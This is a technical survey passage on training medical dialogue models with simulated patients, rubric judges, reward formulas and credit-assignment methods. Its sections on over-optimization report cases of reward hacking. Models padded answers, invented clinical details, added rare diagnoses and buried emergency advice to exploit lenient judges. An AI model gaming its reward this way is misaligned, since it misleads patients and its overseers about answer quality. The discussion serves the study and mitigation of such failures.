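A simulated patient always reveals a planted fact truthfully when asked the right question, and a doctor model could come to rely on this. Many real patients cannot name their blood pressure pill, and some have stopped taking it without telling anyone. When a patient can't name the pill, it helps to ask them to read the label or find the packet. A model is unlikely to learn to do this if its simulated patients always know the name when asked properly.

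The unlocking question can also be too narrow. "Have you started any new medicines in the past month?" is a good question for someone with sudden swelling and could well lead a real patient to mention the pill. But the instructions for this case, read literally, require a question about the drug's name or class. If the simulated patient withheld the pill, the doctor model would get no credit for a question that works on real patients. In the printed conversation, the doctor asks for the "exact name", the same wording as in the patient's instructions. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether the doctor model learned that phrase in training.

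The model may also learn to treat every vague answer as concealment. In the planted-fact cases, an answer like "a blood pressure pill" leaves out the fact needed for the diagnosis, and at level 3 a patient who deflects is hiding something. Most people who answer vaguely are just being brief, and pressing them takes time and may annoy them. The ordinary cases, which make up 83% of the training mix, should limit this effect because they contain no planted fact.

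Persistent questioning is also useful. In a case written by clinicians, a woman demanded surgery for a self-diagnosed fistula (an abnormal passage between organs). The model without ResidencyRL training accepted her account and never asked whether she might be pregnant. The trained model questioned her until she admitted that she had no fistula, and it kept asking about pregnancy when she deflected. A reviewing physician praised this as an important safety catch.

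Testing a model on different simulators can reveal habits that depend on the one used in training. Liévin and colleagues tried two sets of cases from AgentClinic, a benchmark with its own simulated patients. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one and from 53.5% to 60.0% on the other, but neither gain was statistically significant. This test would not reveal a habit that exploits something common to all language models.

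Some newer simulators make disclosure depend on more than the wording of a question. *PatientAct* (2026), which simulates therapy clients, gives each fact a required trust level from 1 to 4 and several topics that bring it to mind. Trust starts at 2.5, which is enough for the client to describe a general mood but not the most painful memories. If the therapist raises a sensitive topic too early, the client shows discomfort or avoids it. This is closer to how people confide, but a model trained with the simulator would still learn whatever raises the simulated client's trust level.

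*MedConceal* (2026) takes its patients' hidden concerns from conversations on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where clinicians answer medical questions. The concerns include mistaken beliefs about side effects that influence whether someone accepts treatment. In such a case, asking for a drug's name would not reveal the problem, because the doctor needs to find out what the patient believes about the drug.

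### Whether simulated patients resemble real ones

Liévin and colleagues asked clinicians whether the patients in 100 pairs of consultations seemed realistic, and the clinicians said yes for 99. The researchers had excluded three of the 100 cases from their comparison of the models because the simulator had departed from the intended course. Clinicians had designed these patients with a separate simulation set-up, so the result does not directly describe the generated cases used in training. Most importantly, the clinicians judged whether each patient's behaviour was plausible, and a set of plausible patients can still be far more cooperative, or more alike, than real patients.

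PatientSim's result has a similar limit. Four general practitioners talked to 108 simulated patients for 10 to 15 minutes each and rated them an average of 3.89 out of 4 across six criteria. The doctors knew which personality each patient was supposed to have, which makes that personality easier to recognize. Kyung and colleagues did not compare the conversations with transcripts of real patients.

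*Think Like a Doctor* (2026) found that PatientSim's patients, despite their high rating, often gave enough detail for a diagnosis. The study instructed them to be vaguer about where a symptom was, what it felt like, when it began, how long it lasted and what made it better or worse. Clinicians found these patients more realistic than the originals. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) likewise names oversharing and too little variety in behaviour as the most common problems.

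Real consultations are private, so researchers often use acted ones for comparison. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,095 replies from ten models with those of doctors in training who played the patients in 21 acted consultations about breathing problems. The models replied to the doctor's lines from those consultations.

| Measure | Human actors | Range across the ten models |
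|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 12.9 | 11.8 to 89.7 |
| Interjections and fillers per reply | 1.12 | 0.48 to 0.96 |
| Similarity in meaning to the doctor's last message (1 is the maximum) | 0.597 | 0.665 to 0.730 |

The last row matters most for training because every model kept closer to the doctor's question than the actors did. A doctor model that practises on these simulated patients therefore gets little experience of someone who answers a different question or drifts off the subject. Because the doctor's lines were fixed, the comparison could not test how a patient's reply changes the doctor's next question.

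In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) asked 50 psychology undergraduates to tell dialogues with GPT-4o patients from acted ones. The students correctly identified 81% of the human dialogues but only 42% of the simulated ones, partly because they tended to label dialogues as human. A short hint that computers are more formal and avoid fillers raised detection of the simulated patients from 32% to 52%. Two clinical educators found false or invented information in 2.8% of the replies. At that rate, a 20-turn consultation would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one such reply if errors were independent.

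*The Average Patient* (2026) uses questionnaires completed by thousands of real people instead of transcripts. The researchers told 17 models to answer as patients with a given severity of depression, anxiety or another condition, then compared each model only with real people who had the same total score. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, people with high totals answered "not at all" on 10–15% of the items, because even severely depressed people lack some symptoms. The models did so on 0–4.5%. Across the questionnaires, the models' answers varied less than real people's, by a factor of 1.5 to 11.

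The researchers explain this with an upper limit on how much simulated patients can differ, measured as entropy (H) in bits:

H(answers) ≤ H(case descriptions) + Σₖ H(answer k | case description)

The first term on the right is the variety in the descriptions, and the second is the randomness that remains in each answer once the model has its description. A description that gives only one of four severity levels contributes at most 2 bits, enough to distinguish four patients. Models also give nearly the same answers each time they receive the same description, so their patients all resemble a typical case. More randomness would add variety but would not reproduce how symptoms occur together in real people.

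People who faked an illness answered more like real patients than the models did. In one study in the comparison, students who had pretended to be injured to get a tuition discount answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores, a difference small enough to be chance. The figure for the 17 models was at most 0.37. These students were not trained actors, but the result gives some reason to trust tests with patient actors more than tests with simulated patients.

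The lack of variety also distorted a test of an AI interviewer. When the simulated patients were given only a severity level, they seemed to have nearly every symptom, so the test could not show whether the interviewer recognized when a symptom was absent. The interviewer placed only a quarter of these patients in the intended severity band, compared with about half of those given a real person's symptom profile. Having the model put a real person's profile into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

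ResidencyRL's patient records are much more detailed and also list symptoms the patient does not have, so these patients should vary more than those defined by severity alone. But a language model wrote the records, and it may favour typical cases too. On a questionnaire about physical symptoms, models playing patients reported fainting in 21% of cases, compared with 76% of real people with the same total scores. A doctor model that rarely encounters unexpected symptoms in training may not learn to ask about them.

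A direct test would be to ask real and simulated patients the same questions and compare what they disclose. An Oxford trial made a related comparison between simulated users and members of the public. Transcripts of real consultations, like those Google used to train the first AMIE, could also help.

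## How automated judges turn a consultation into a score

The doctor model learns from a simulated consultation only through the score it receives. A judge may overlook a question about a blood pressure pill, or give full marks to a reply that buries the emergency advice near the end. Training then reinforces the wrong behaviour, even if the simulated patient was realistic. Baichuan-M2 scores each conversation against new criteria from a trained generator, while ResidencyRL applies the same criteria to every case.

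### Writing criteria for each conversation

The Baichuan-M2 Team first prompted a language model to write the rubrics. These rubrics were too similar from case to case and sometimes missed the main point, so the team brought in medical experts to set the dimensions to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy, the logic of the questioning and empathy. A model wrote candidate criteria, and the experts picked the ones that suited each case. They gave each criterion a whole-number weight from −10 to 10, with negative weights for things a doctor should not do.

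A language model then expanded this expert-selected set into a much larger one, which the team used to train the rubric generator. Like the patient simulator, the generator is fairly small to keep costs down. In multi-turn training, it writes criteria based on the conversation so far, and the judge scores the doctor's next reply against them. If the woman with the swollen lips has just mentioned a blood pressure pill, the generator can add a criterion that rewards asking which one.

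The team tested the generator on 100 cases and reported 92.7% agreement with experts, but the test was lenient. GPT-4.1 was used to compare the criteria, and two counted as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension. Asking for the name of the pill and asking when the swelling began could both count as logical questioning, although only the name helps identify the cause. Two matching criteria could also have very different weights. The experts had chosen from candidates written by a model, so the test could not detect an important criterion that was missing from the candidates.

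Training may not require a separate rubric for every case. *Rubricon* (2026) and several other studies in this section use HealthBench, an OpenAI test of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 doctors. *Health-SCORE* (2026) used it to compare different rubrics as training rewards. Selecting the relevant criteria from a shared set worked better than generating a rubric for each case, and about as well as using HealthBench's own case-specific criteria. Baichuan-M2's rubric generator may do better than the one tested here, because it was trained on criteria that experts had picked.

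### From verdicts to a number

The judge answers yes or no for each criterion. *Baichuan-M3* gives the formula that combines the answers:

R_task = (Σ wᵢaᵢ − Σ_{wᵢ<0} wᵢ) / Σ |wᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and aᵢ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the reply and 0 if not. Subtracting the negative weights keeps the score between 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to the swollen-lips case with three invented criteria.

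| Reply | Advises emergency care (+10) | Says to stop lisinopril (+5) | Insists it is an allergy (−5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 |
| C | No | No | No | 0.25 |

Reply C gets a quarter of the marks just for avoiding a mistake, so even an empty reply would earn something.

The judge also misapplied negative criteria. When a single prompt asked whether a reply conformed to the criterion, the judge often answered whether the reply was good, not whether it contained the unwanted behaviour. In the example, the judge would answer yes for reply A, which never mentions an allergy, and no for reply B, which insists on one. A's score would drop to 0.75 and B's would rise to 0.75, so GRPO would not favour the right advice over a misdiagnosis. The Baichuan-M2 Team fixed this with two prompts. One describes an acceptable reply and asks whether the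 reply being judged is acceptable. The other describes an unacceptable reply and asks whether the reply being judged is unacceptable.

### A bonus for short answers

A model rewarded for meeting criteria tends to cover everything, which makes its answers long and repetitive. The Baichuan-M2 Team therefore added a bonus for brevity:

R = R_rubric + 4/√L

L is the length of the answer in tokens. An answer of 6,400 tokens gets a bonus of 0.05, one of 1,600 gets 0.1 and one of 400 gets 0.2. Cutting an answer from 1,600 tokens to 400 raises the score as much as meeting criteria that carry a tenth of the rubric's total weight.

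Giving every short answer a bonus could teach the model to say almost nothing. *Baichuan-M2* therefore gives the bonus only when the group of attempts has passed a quality threshold. The paper says the bonus then goes to high-performing answers, but the formula excludes only about the bottom fifth of the group. On a sample of HealthBench, answers became shorter while scores continued to rise.

### Checking facts separately

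The rubric reward also encouraged Baichuan-M2 to make things up. Once the model met the common criteria, it could raise its score slightly by adding rarer clinical details, some of them false. *Baichuan-M3* adds a fact checker that works alongside the rubric judge. An 8-billion-parameter model splits each answer into separate claims. A second model searches clinical guidelines and other medical sources, then labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain.

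Simply penalizing the share of false claims would create two new loopholes. The model could dilute its errors with many true but useless statements, or avoid errors by saying very little. To prevent dilution, the developers group claims that mean the same thing and give more weight to those central to the answer. To prevent excessive caution, they apply the penalty mainly to answers that already score well on the rubric:

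R = R_task + λ(R_task) × R_fact

R_fact runs from 0, when every claim is supported, to −1, when none is. The multiplier λ is below 0.01 for an answer with a rubric score of 0.75. It rises to 0.5 at a score of 0.85 and above 0.99 at a score of 0.95. A mediocre answer therefore loses almost no reward for an invented drug dose. The developers accept this so that the model learns to reason about a case before it faces strict checks.

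The penalty cut refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 65.1. A fixed penalty that ignored the rubric score reduced false claims by about as much but severely damaged reasoning. These figures come from a stricter version of the checker used in training, so they could leave out errors that the checker missed then.

The checker's small model finds only 73% of the claims that GPT-5 finds in the same answers. To save time, the system reuses earlier verdicts for similarly worded claims, so it can treat two different doses as the same. Medical sources cannot confirm what a patient said, so an invented symptom needs a different check, such as comparing the doctor's notes with the transcript.

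### The ResidencyRL reward

ResidencyRL scores the complete consultation, along with the diagnosis, urgency level, management plan and notes that the doctor model files at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 26 items, nearly all of them from 1 to 5, and the formula converts each score s to (s − 1)/4, so a 3 becomes 0.5. Separate calls to Gemini cover different topics. Each call includes the true case and only the other material relevant to its topic, which keeps a kind tone from influencing the check on drug doses.

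The reward combines six dimensions and subtracts penalties:

R = 3 × (2/9 diagnosis + 3/9 management + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 intake + 1/9 style) − penalties

Intake means history-taking. The table works through an invented consultation with the right diagnosis and excellent notes but a thin history.

| Dimension | Weight | Score | Contribution to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
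| Diagnosis | 2/9 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Management | 3/9 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Communication | 1/9 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Documentation | 1/9 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Intake | 1/9 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Style | 1/9 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Total | | | 2.17 |

Raising intake from 0.25 to 1 would add only 0.25, the same as raising management from 0.75 to 1. The question about the blood pressure pill therefore raises the score mainly by improving the diagnosis and plan, which carry five ninths of the weight. A question that changes neither adds little to the score, even if a careful doctor would ask it.

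Long consultations also lose points, starting with 0.1 at 30 turns and reaching 1 at 40. If the penalty rises evenly, a 32-turn consultation loses 0.28, more than the whole gain from the better history. Liévin and colleagues added this penalty because the doctor model otherwise listed every possible symptom instead of following up a likely explanation.

Serious errors carry much larger penalties. The doctor model loses 3 points for recommending a treatment the patient should not have, 2 for inventing information about the patient, 2 for revealing the clinician's plan during the conversation, and 1 for any other safety problem. Cases with a difficult or deceptive patient have extra penalties, including 3 points for missing a red flag. Missing a red flag would reduce the score of the consultation in the table from 2.17 to −0.83. Even an otherwise perfect consultation would score 0, so the doctor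 model cannot make up for the error with good notes or a friendly manner.

However, total penalties are capped at 3, so once the doctor model has missed a red flag, recommending a dangerous drug adds no further penalty. The red-flag penalty applies only to the difficult cases, which make up 2% of the training mix. In other cases, a missed red flag affects the reward through the diagnosis and management scores or the 1-point penalty for other safety problems.

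GRPO compares attempts at the same case with each other, so a penalty or a high score has no effect if every attempt receives it. Documentation scores reached their ceiling almost immediately in training, and after that they could do little to distinguish attempts.

### Comparing the judge with clinicians

Liévin and colleagues compared an automated judge with clinicians on 97 pairs of consultations. In each pair, the original model and the trained model handled the same case. Clinicians chose the consultation they preferred, without knowing which model was which. The judge scored each consultation from 1 to 5 on criteria specific to the case, and the researchers subtracted the original model's score from the trained model's.

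| Clinicians' preference | Cases | Median gain in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 85 | 0.61 |
| Original model, or no preference | 12 | 0.31 |

The judge's scores follow the clinicians' preferences to some extent, since the gain was larger, by a statistically significant margin, in cases where clinicians preferred the trained model. But the scores are also biased towards the trained model. In the other 12 cases, clinicians preferred the original model in 10 and had no preference in 2, yet the median gain was still positive. Liévin and colleagues think this bias probably arose because training had optimized the model against similar automated scores.

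Twelve cases are too few to measure the bias precisely. Agreement with clinicians would also be a weak test, because a judge that always chose the trained model would agree with them in 88% of cases. The comparison covers only the judge used for evaluation, which had criteria specific to each case. The training reward came from a different judge, which used a fixed set of items. The two judges share a model family and a similar method, but the result does not show how well the reward matches clinical judgement.

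The evaluation judge gives consultations that are cut short the lowest score on every criterion. Otherwise, a doctor model could earn full marks on the negative criteria, which cover harmful actions, by ending the conversation early.

The choice of judge can change a score by more than training does. *Rubricon* had three models grade the same saved answers to HealthBench questions, using the same criteria written by doctors. The average score was 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.68 with GPT-5 mini and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. But all three scored the model trained with Rubricon about 0.03 higher than one trained with a rival method, so comparisons under one judge can be informative even when the score itself means little.

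### When a higher score means a worse answer

Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that exploits the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric. Early on, a higher score may reflect a better consultation. With enough training, exploiting these flaws may become easier than improving the consultation, and the score can keep rising while quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

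Models can exploit medical rewards in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that models added rare diseases to every list of diagnoses in case one was right, and that the judge favoured diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. The paper introduced a penalty for both. A diagnosis counted as too vague if it matched most of the related but wrong diagnoses recorded in the original case.

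*Baichuan-M3* reports that the reward for its predecessor, Baichuan-M2, was "highly susceptible" to hacking. Baichuan-M2 learned to write long answers, use defensive templates and invent details. The developers blame rubrics based only on the question, which gave the model a fixed target. They now look for answers that score well despite hidden defects. A model proposes new criteria to catch those defects, and human experts review them. A criterion is added to the rubric only if the model in training often violates it, and is removed once the violations stop. The developers tested the fact penalty in a separate experiment but report no such test of these changing criteria.

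### Errors by the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a rising score came from the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers. On answers Qwen gave before this training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

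Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the judge had newly given credit and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected:

Exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria the panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

With the weak judge, this rate climbed from 39% to 65%, so most of the apparent progress late in training was false. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while under the strong judge they kept improving until training ended.

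About a third of the wrongly credited criteria required several things, and the judge gave credit when one was missing. For example, a judge might credit "tells the patient to stop lisinopril and go to an emergency department" when the answer only told her to stop the drug. In other cases, the judge read an unstated point into the answer or accepted a related topic as the right one. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many. Splitting criteria that require several things into single requirements might therefore help with either judge.

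*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues the opposite, that training is robust to erroneous rewards, and its experiments include HealthBench rubrics. Both findings could be true, but for different kinds of error. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many attempts because they don't consistently favor any style of answer. But if the judge always accepts half of a two-part requirement, the model can learn to supply only the easier half.

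A stronger judge does not make up for a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even after training with the strong judge, the trained model got higher scores than the untrained one from models grading with the rubric, but models comparing the answers without the rubric rated the untrained model's as better. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

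### Points that make up for each other

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and traced much of it to adding up points across criteria. Suppose a rubric for the swollen lips gives 5 points for advising emergency care and 2 points each for five pieces of general advice. An answer that gives all the general advice but never mentions emergency care scores 10 out of 15, while one that says only "Go to an emergency department now" scores 5. General advice is also easier to produce, because the model doesn't have to work out what is wrong.

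The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a reward of this kind. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case rose from 26.6 to 32.1. They also scored the answers on separate criteria, agreed on by doctors, for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. That score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

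The reward had this problem before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Removing the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it.

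Long answers were a symptom more than the cause, since cutting them by 42% left the score on the doctors' criteria unchanged. Grouping the same criteria, so that the model got credit only when it met every criterion in a group, recovered a third of the loss. For a group with total weight W, the credit is

W × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. One failure makes the whole product zero. If emergency care formed a group with two pieces of general advice, the long answer in the example would drop from 10 points to 6. But the short answer would get nothing, because it gives only one of the three items in its group. Grouping therefore works only if every criterion in a group is truly necessary.

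The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and the detailed score to 35.0. The untrained model still scored much higher on the doctors' criteria, at 54.1, partly because it gave cautious answers, but those answers met few of the detailed requirements. A language model applied both sets of criteria, so these scores do not directly measure what doctors would think.

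*ConRub-Med* (2026) points to yes-or-no scoring as another part of the problem. Models trained with it earned higher rewards than models trained with three possible verdicts (0.78 to 0.80 against 0.75), but in a matched comparison they averaged lower on medical tests (49.3 against 51.5). Under yes-or-no scoring, a longer answer can touch on more criteria and get full credit for each, even when some of the added content is unsupported. Scores also bunched together at the top. Over training, the share of groups in which every attempt had the same reward rose from 2.8% to 7.7%, and such groups give GRPO no training signal.

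### Whether ResidencyRL escaped the problem

These experiments used fairly small models and mostly scored single answers, whereas ResidencyRL trained a much stronger model on complete consultations. Its reward also adds up scores, so excellent notes can partly make up for a poor plan. The large penalties limit this, but only for the errors they cover.

Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their judge illustrates Goodhart's law, but reply that the gains transfer to tests with different cases, simulated patients and scoring methods, which they regard as evidence against pure reward hacking. Their strongest evidence is that clinicians preferred the trained model in 85 of 97 cases, because no language model chose the winner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored the follow-up care and cancer consultations, so those results may share the reward's flaws. AgentClinic is more independent, but the gains on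 it were not statistically significant.

Liévin and colleagues note that their training run was short, so it is unclear how much this kind of reward can improve a model. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the weak judge improved on HealthBench for 200 steps, then began to decline. Early gains on an outside test therefore do not rule out a later decline if training continues with the same judge.

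## Crediting the right question in a long conversation

When a judge gives one score to the whole consultation, the doctor model learns little about its individual questions, even if the score is accurate, because GRPO gives every message in an attempt the same credit. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Training on more cases helps, but slowly. If 20 questions affected the score equally and independently, each would account for a twentieth of the variation between attempts. Developers have tried to speed up learning by scoring smaller pieces of the conversation or measuring what each question adds.

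### From a single reply to a whole consultation

ResidencyRL scores the consultation as a whole, while *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is at the opposite extreme, with a judge scoring every message the doctor model sends. The two Baichuan models fall between these extremes or near one of them.

| System | What gets a score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | A fragment: the doctor's next reply, given the conversation so far | What the patient's answer will reveal |
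| Doctor-R1 | Every turn, plus the final diagnosis | How much a question helped several turns later |
| Baichuan-M3 | Each of four stages: interview, possible diagnoses, tests, final diagnosis | Which question in a long interview was the useful one |
| ResidencyRL | The whole consultation, with the forms filed at the end | Which message earned or lost the points |

Scoring a small part of the consultation shows the model which message to change, but the judge has to guess where that message will lead. "Do you take any medicines?" looks routine, and its value becomes clear only when the patient names lisinopril a few turns later. Scoring the whole consultation takes that answer into account, but the score doesn't show which message led to it.

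### Stages and step penalties

*Baichuan-M3* gives each stage of a consultation its own goals and reward. A consultation moves on to the next stage only if its score passes a threshold, so a poor interview never reaches the diagnosis stage. This keeps early mistakes from harming later training, but it probably also gives the model less practice at diagnosing from an incomplete history, or at noticing that the history is incomplete.

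Within a consultation, a second check looks for faulty steps, such as a repeated question. Each fault has a factor between 0 and 1, and the most serious fault in a step determines that step's factor γ. The step's advantage is then

Aⱼ = (γⱼR − mean) / standard deviation

where R is the score for the attempt. The mean and standard deviation come from the group's scores before any penalties. *Baichuan-M3* suggests a factor of about 0.1 for repetition and 0.9 for stiff wording. The table applies them to an attempt that scores 0.8, in two invented groups.

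| Step | Early in training (mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.1) | Later (mean 0.79, standard deviation 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Stiff wording | +1.2 | −3.5 |
| Repeated question | −5.2 | −35.5 |

Early on, training discourages the repeated question but still reinforces the stiffly worded one. Once the attempts have similar scores, stiff wording also gets a negative advantage, so the model corrects serious faults before small ones. The developers intended this. The effect depends on dividing by the standard deviation, which Baichuan-M2 left out. That division also magnifies any mistakes the step check makes late in training.

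In a comparison of training methods, rewarding the model with a single score for the outcome steadily improved its rubric score, but the model repeated itself more. Subtracting a repetition penalty from the whole consultation's score fixed the repetition but made the conversation much less logical, perhaps because the penalty also fell on the sensible questions around the repeated one. Penalizing individual steps reduced repetition and kept the conversation coherent. GPT-5 rated both repetition and coherence.

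The factor never exceeds 1, so this method can reduce the credit for a bad step but cannot add credit for a good one. If the doctor model asks for the name of the pill and then misdiagnoses the swelling, the low score still counts against the question.

### A judge for every turn

Doctor-R1 rewards each turn separately from the final diagnosis, so a good question can earn a reward even if the diagnosis is wrong. Lai and colleagues trained the doctor model from Qwen3-8B and used other copies of Qwen3-8B as the patient and the judge. The judge rates each message from −5 to 5 on eight dimensions. A negative rating for safety sets the reward for that turn to −1, and a negative rating for reasoning or medical accuracy sets it to −0.75. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted average of the ratings, scaled to a maximum of 1. At the end of the consultation, the doctor model receives a separate reward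 of 1 for a correct diagnosis or 0.5 for a partly correct one.

Information gathering has a weight of 0.8 out of a total of 6.2, so raising that rating from 0 to 5 adds 0.13 to the turn's reward. Raising both empathy and humility, which have weights of 0.5 each, from 0 to 5 adds a combined 0.16. A warm, modest message can therefore receive a slightly higher reward than a well-chosen question.

The results fit these weights. Lai and colleagues retrained the model without the turn-by-turn reward and tested both versions on MAQuE, a benchmark with simulated patients.

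| MAQuE score | Without turn rewards | With turn rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Coverage of relevant information | 36.1 | 38.5 |
| Relevance of questions | 82.1 | 87.5 |
| Empathy | 63.2 | 93.8 |

Rewarding each turn raised the HealthBench score from 32.6 to 36.3. Diagnosis clearly improved, but the model's manner changed far more than the amount of information it collected. Baichuan-M2, which had no reward for each turn, reached a coverage of 44.6.

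The automatic penalties for unsafe messages may also help. On 500 HealthBench cases, 1.8% of answers got a negative safety rating without the penalties, compared with 0.8% with them. That is a difference of about five answers, and the ratings came from the researchers' own evaluator.

### Rewarding a question for what it finds

A judge's opinion of a question matters less if a program can check whether the question drew out any information. *Note2Chat* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) based this check on hospital discharge notes. It extracted the findings that the original doctor had recorded in the history, and a simulated patient answered from them. The 4,972 patients each had one of ten easily confused conditions, such as heart failure and pneumonia.

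The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. In the whole-dialogue version, each pair was two complete consultations with the same patient. A consultation's score rose with the share of findings collected and with a correct diagnosis, and fell slightly with every turn.

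The other version treats each turn as a separate problem. Before every message, the model writes a private summary of what it knows and a plan for what to do next. Zhou and colleagues then sampled ten possible messages from the same point in the conversation and paired the best with the worst. They scored each message as follows:

- A question earns 1 if it brings out a new finding from the note, and 0 if it does not.
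- A diagnosis earns the share of findings collected so far, multiplied by 1 − rank/5, where rank is the position of the right diagnosis in the model's list.

Rewarding questions and diagnoses on the same scale teaches the model when to stop asking. With half the findings collected and the right diagnosis first in the list, diagnosing earns 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Asking another question is then better only if it has more than a 40% chance of finding something new.

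Both versions had already learned from example dialogues, so comparing them isolates the effect of the preference training. The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right and the average consultation length.

| | Whole-dialogue version | Single-turn version |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 62.8% in 15.8 turns | 60.8% in 20.5 turns |
| After preference training | 62.0% in 27.5 turns | 70.0% in 17.3 turns |

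Scoring whole dialogues made the consultations much longer without making the diagnoses more accurate. The model collected 55% of the findings, compared with 46% for the single-turn version, but the extra ones evidently did little to improve the diagnosis. The private summaries and plans do not explain the difference, because the single-turn version already had them before preference training, when it was slightly less accurate. The amount of data might explain it, since splitting the dialogues into turns yielded 95,811 pairs, compared with 11,403 pairs of whole dialogues.

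The single-turn reward scores each question only on the answer it gets immediately, so a question that finds nothing itself but leads to a better one earns no credit. Every finding counts the same, so learning that the lips began to swell last night earns as much as learning that the pill is lisinopril. A sensible question also earns nothing if the original doctor never recorded an answer to it.

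### Dividing credit among facts

Giving each fact its own value is hard because the value depends on what the doctor already knows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the doctor model starts with a 20% chance of making the right diagnosis in the swollen-lips case. Knowing the drug's name raises this to 60%, knowing that the patient started a new pill two weeks ago raises it to 40%, and knowing both raises it to 90%. The name adds 40 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second. The starting date adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second.

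The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a fact's contribution over every order in which the facts could arrive:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(facts before i, plus i) − v(facts before i)]

Here v is the chance of the right diagnosis given a set of facts. The drug's name is worth 45 points and the starting date 25, which add up to the full gain of 70. The credit for each question doesn't depend on when the doctor asked it.

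ProMed, a training method for medical models, builds its process reward on this idea and calls it Shapley information gain. In *ATPO*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to measure how clinically useful each question is. The main practical difficulty with Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. Ten facts form 1,024 possible sets, and each set needs its own estimate of v, so developers generally have to approximate the values for detailed cases. Any error in v also carries over into the values. If the estimate of v doesn't reflect the fact that lisinopril can cause swelling, the question about the pill will look worthless.

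### Replaying the conversation from the same point

ATPO rewards only the final answer and needs no separate measure of information. A right answer earns 3, a wrong one earns 0, and one in the wrong format earns −1. To find out which questions helped, Cao and colleagues let the conversation branch. The doctor model tries four different messages from the same point, the simulated patient replies to each, and the conversations continue separately.

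A second model, the critic in the usual terminology of reinforcement learning (unlike AMIE's critic, it writes no comments), learns to predict the final reward from any point in the conversation. The average result of the branches below a point serves as its training target. A question's credit is the change in this prediction:

credit for a question = V(after the reply) − V(before the question)

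Suppose the predicted reward is 1.2 when the patient mentions a blood pressure pill and 2.7 once she has named it. Asking for the name earns +1.5. A question about dental work would leave the prediction at 1.2 and earn nothing. If the doctor model then gives the wrong answer, that answer gets 0 − 2.7 = −2.7 but the question about the pill's name keeps its +1.5, whereas GRPO would have penalized both.

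Branching at every turn would quickly require a lot of computation, since four choices over seven questions already make 16,384 conversations. ATPO branches mainly where doing so is likely to be informative, either because the four continuations differ widely in predicted reward or because their average differs from the critic's earlier prediction. Elsewhere it usually keeps one continuation at random.

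Cao and colleagues tested the method on exam questions with details that the doctor model had to request from a simulated patient. The model could ask the patient at most seven questions before answering. The table shows accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. All the trained versions started from Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 53.8% |
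| Then GRPO | 57.9% |
| Then branching at every turn | 61.8% |
| Then ATPO | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted only | 63.2% |

Branching itself accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. Choosing where to branch added 2.3 points here but lost about one point on another exam set, MedMCQA. It did save time, as ATPO took 2.2 hours to reach an accuracy that GRPO reached in 4.9 hours.

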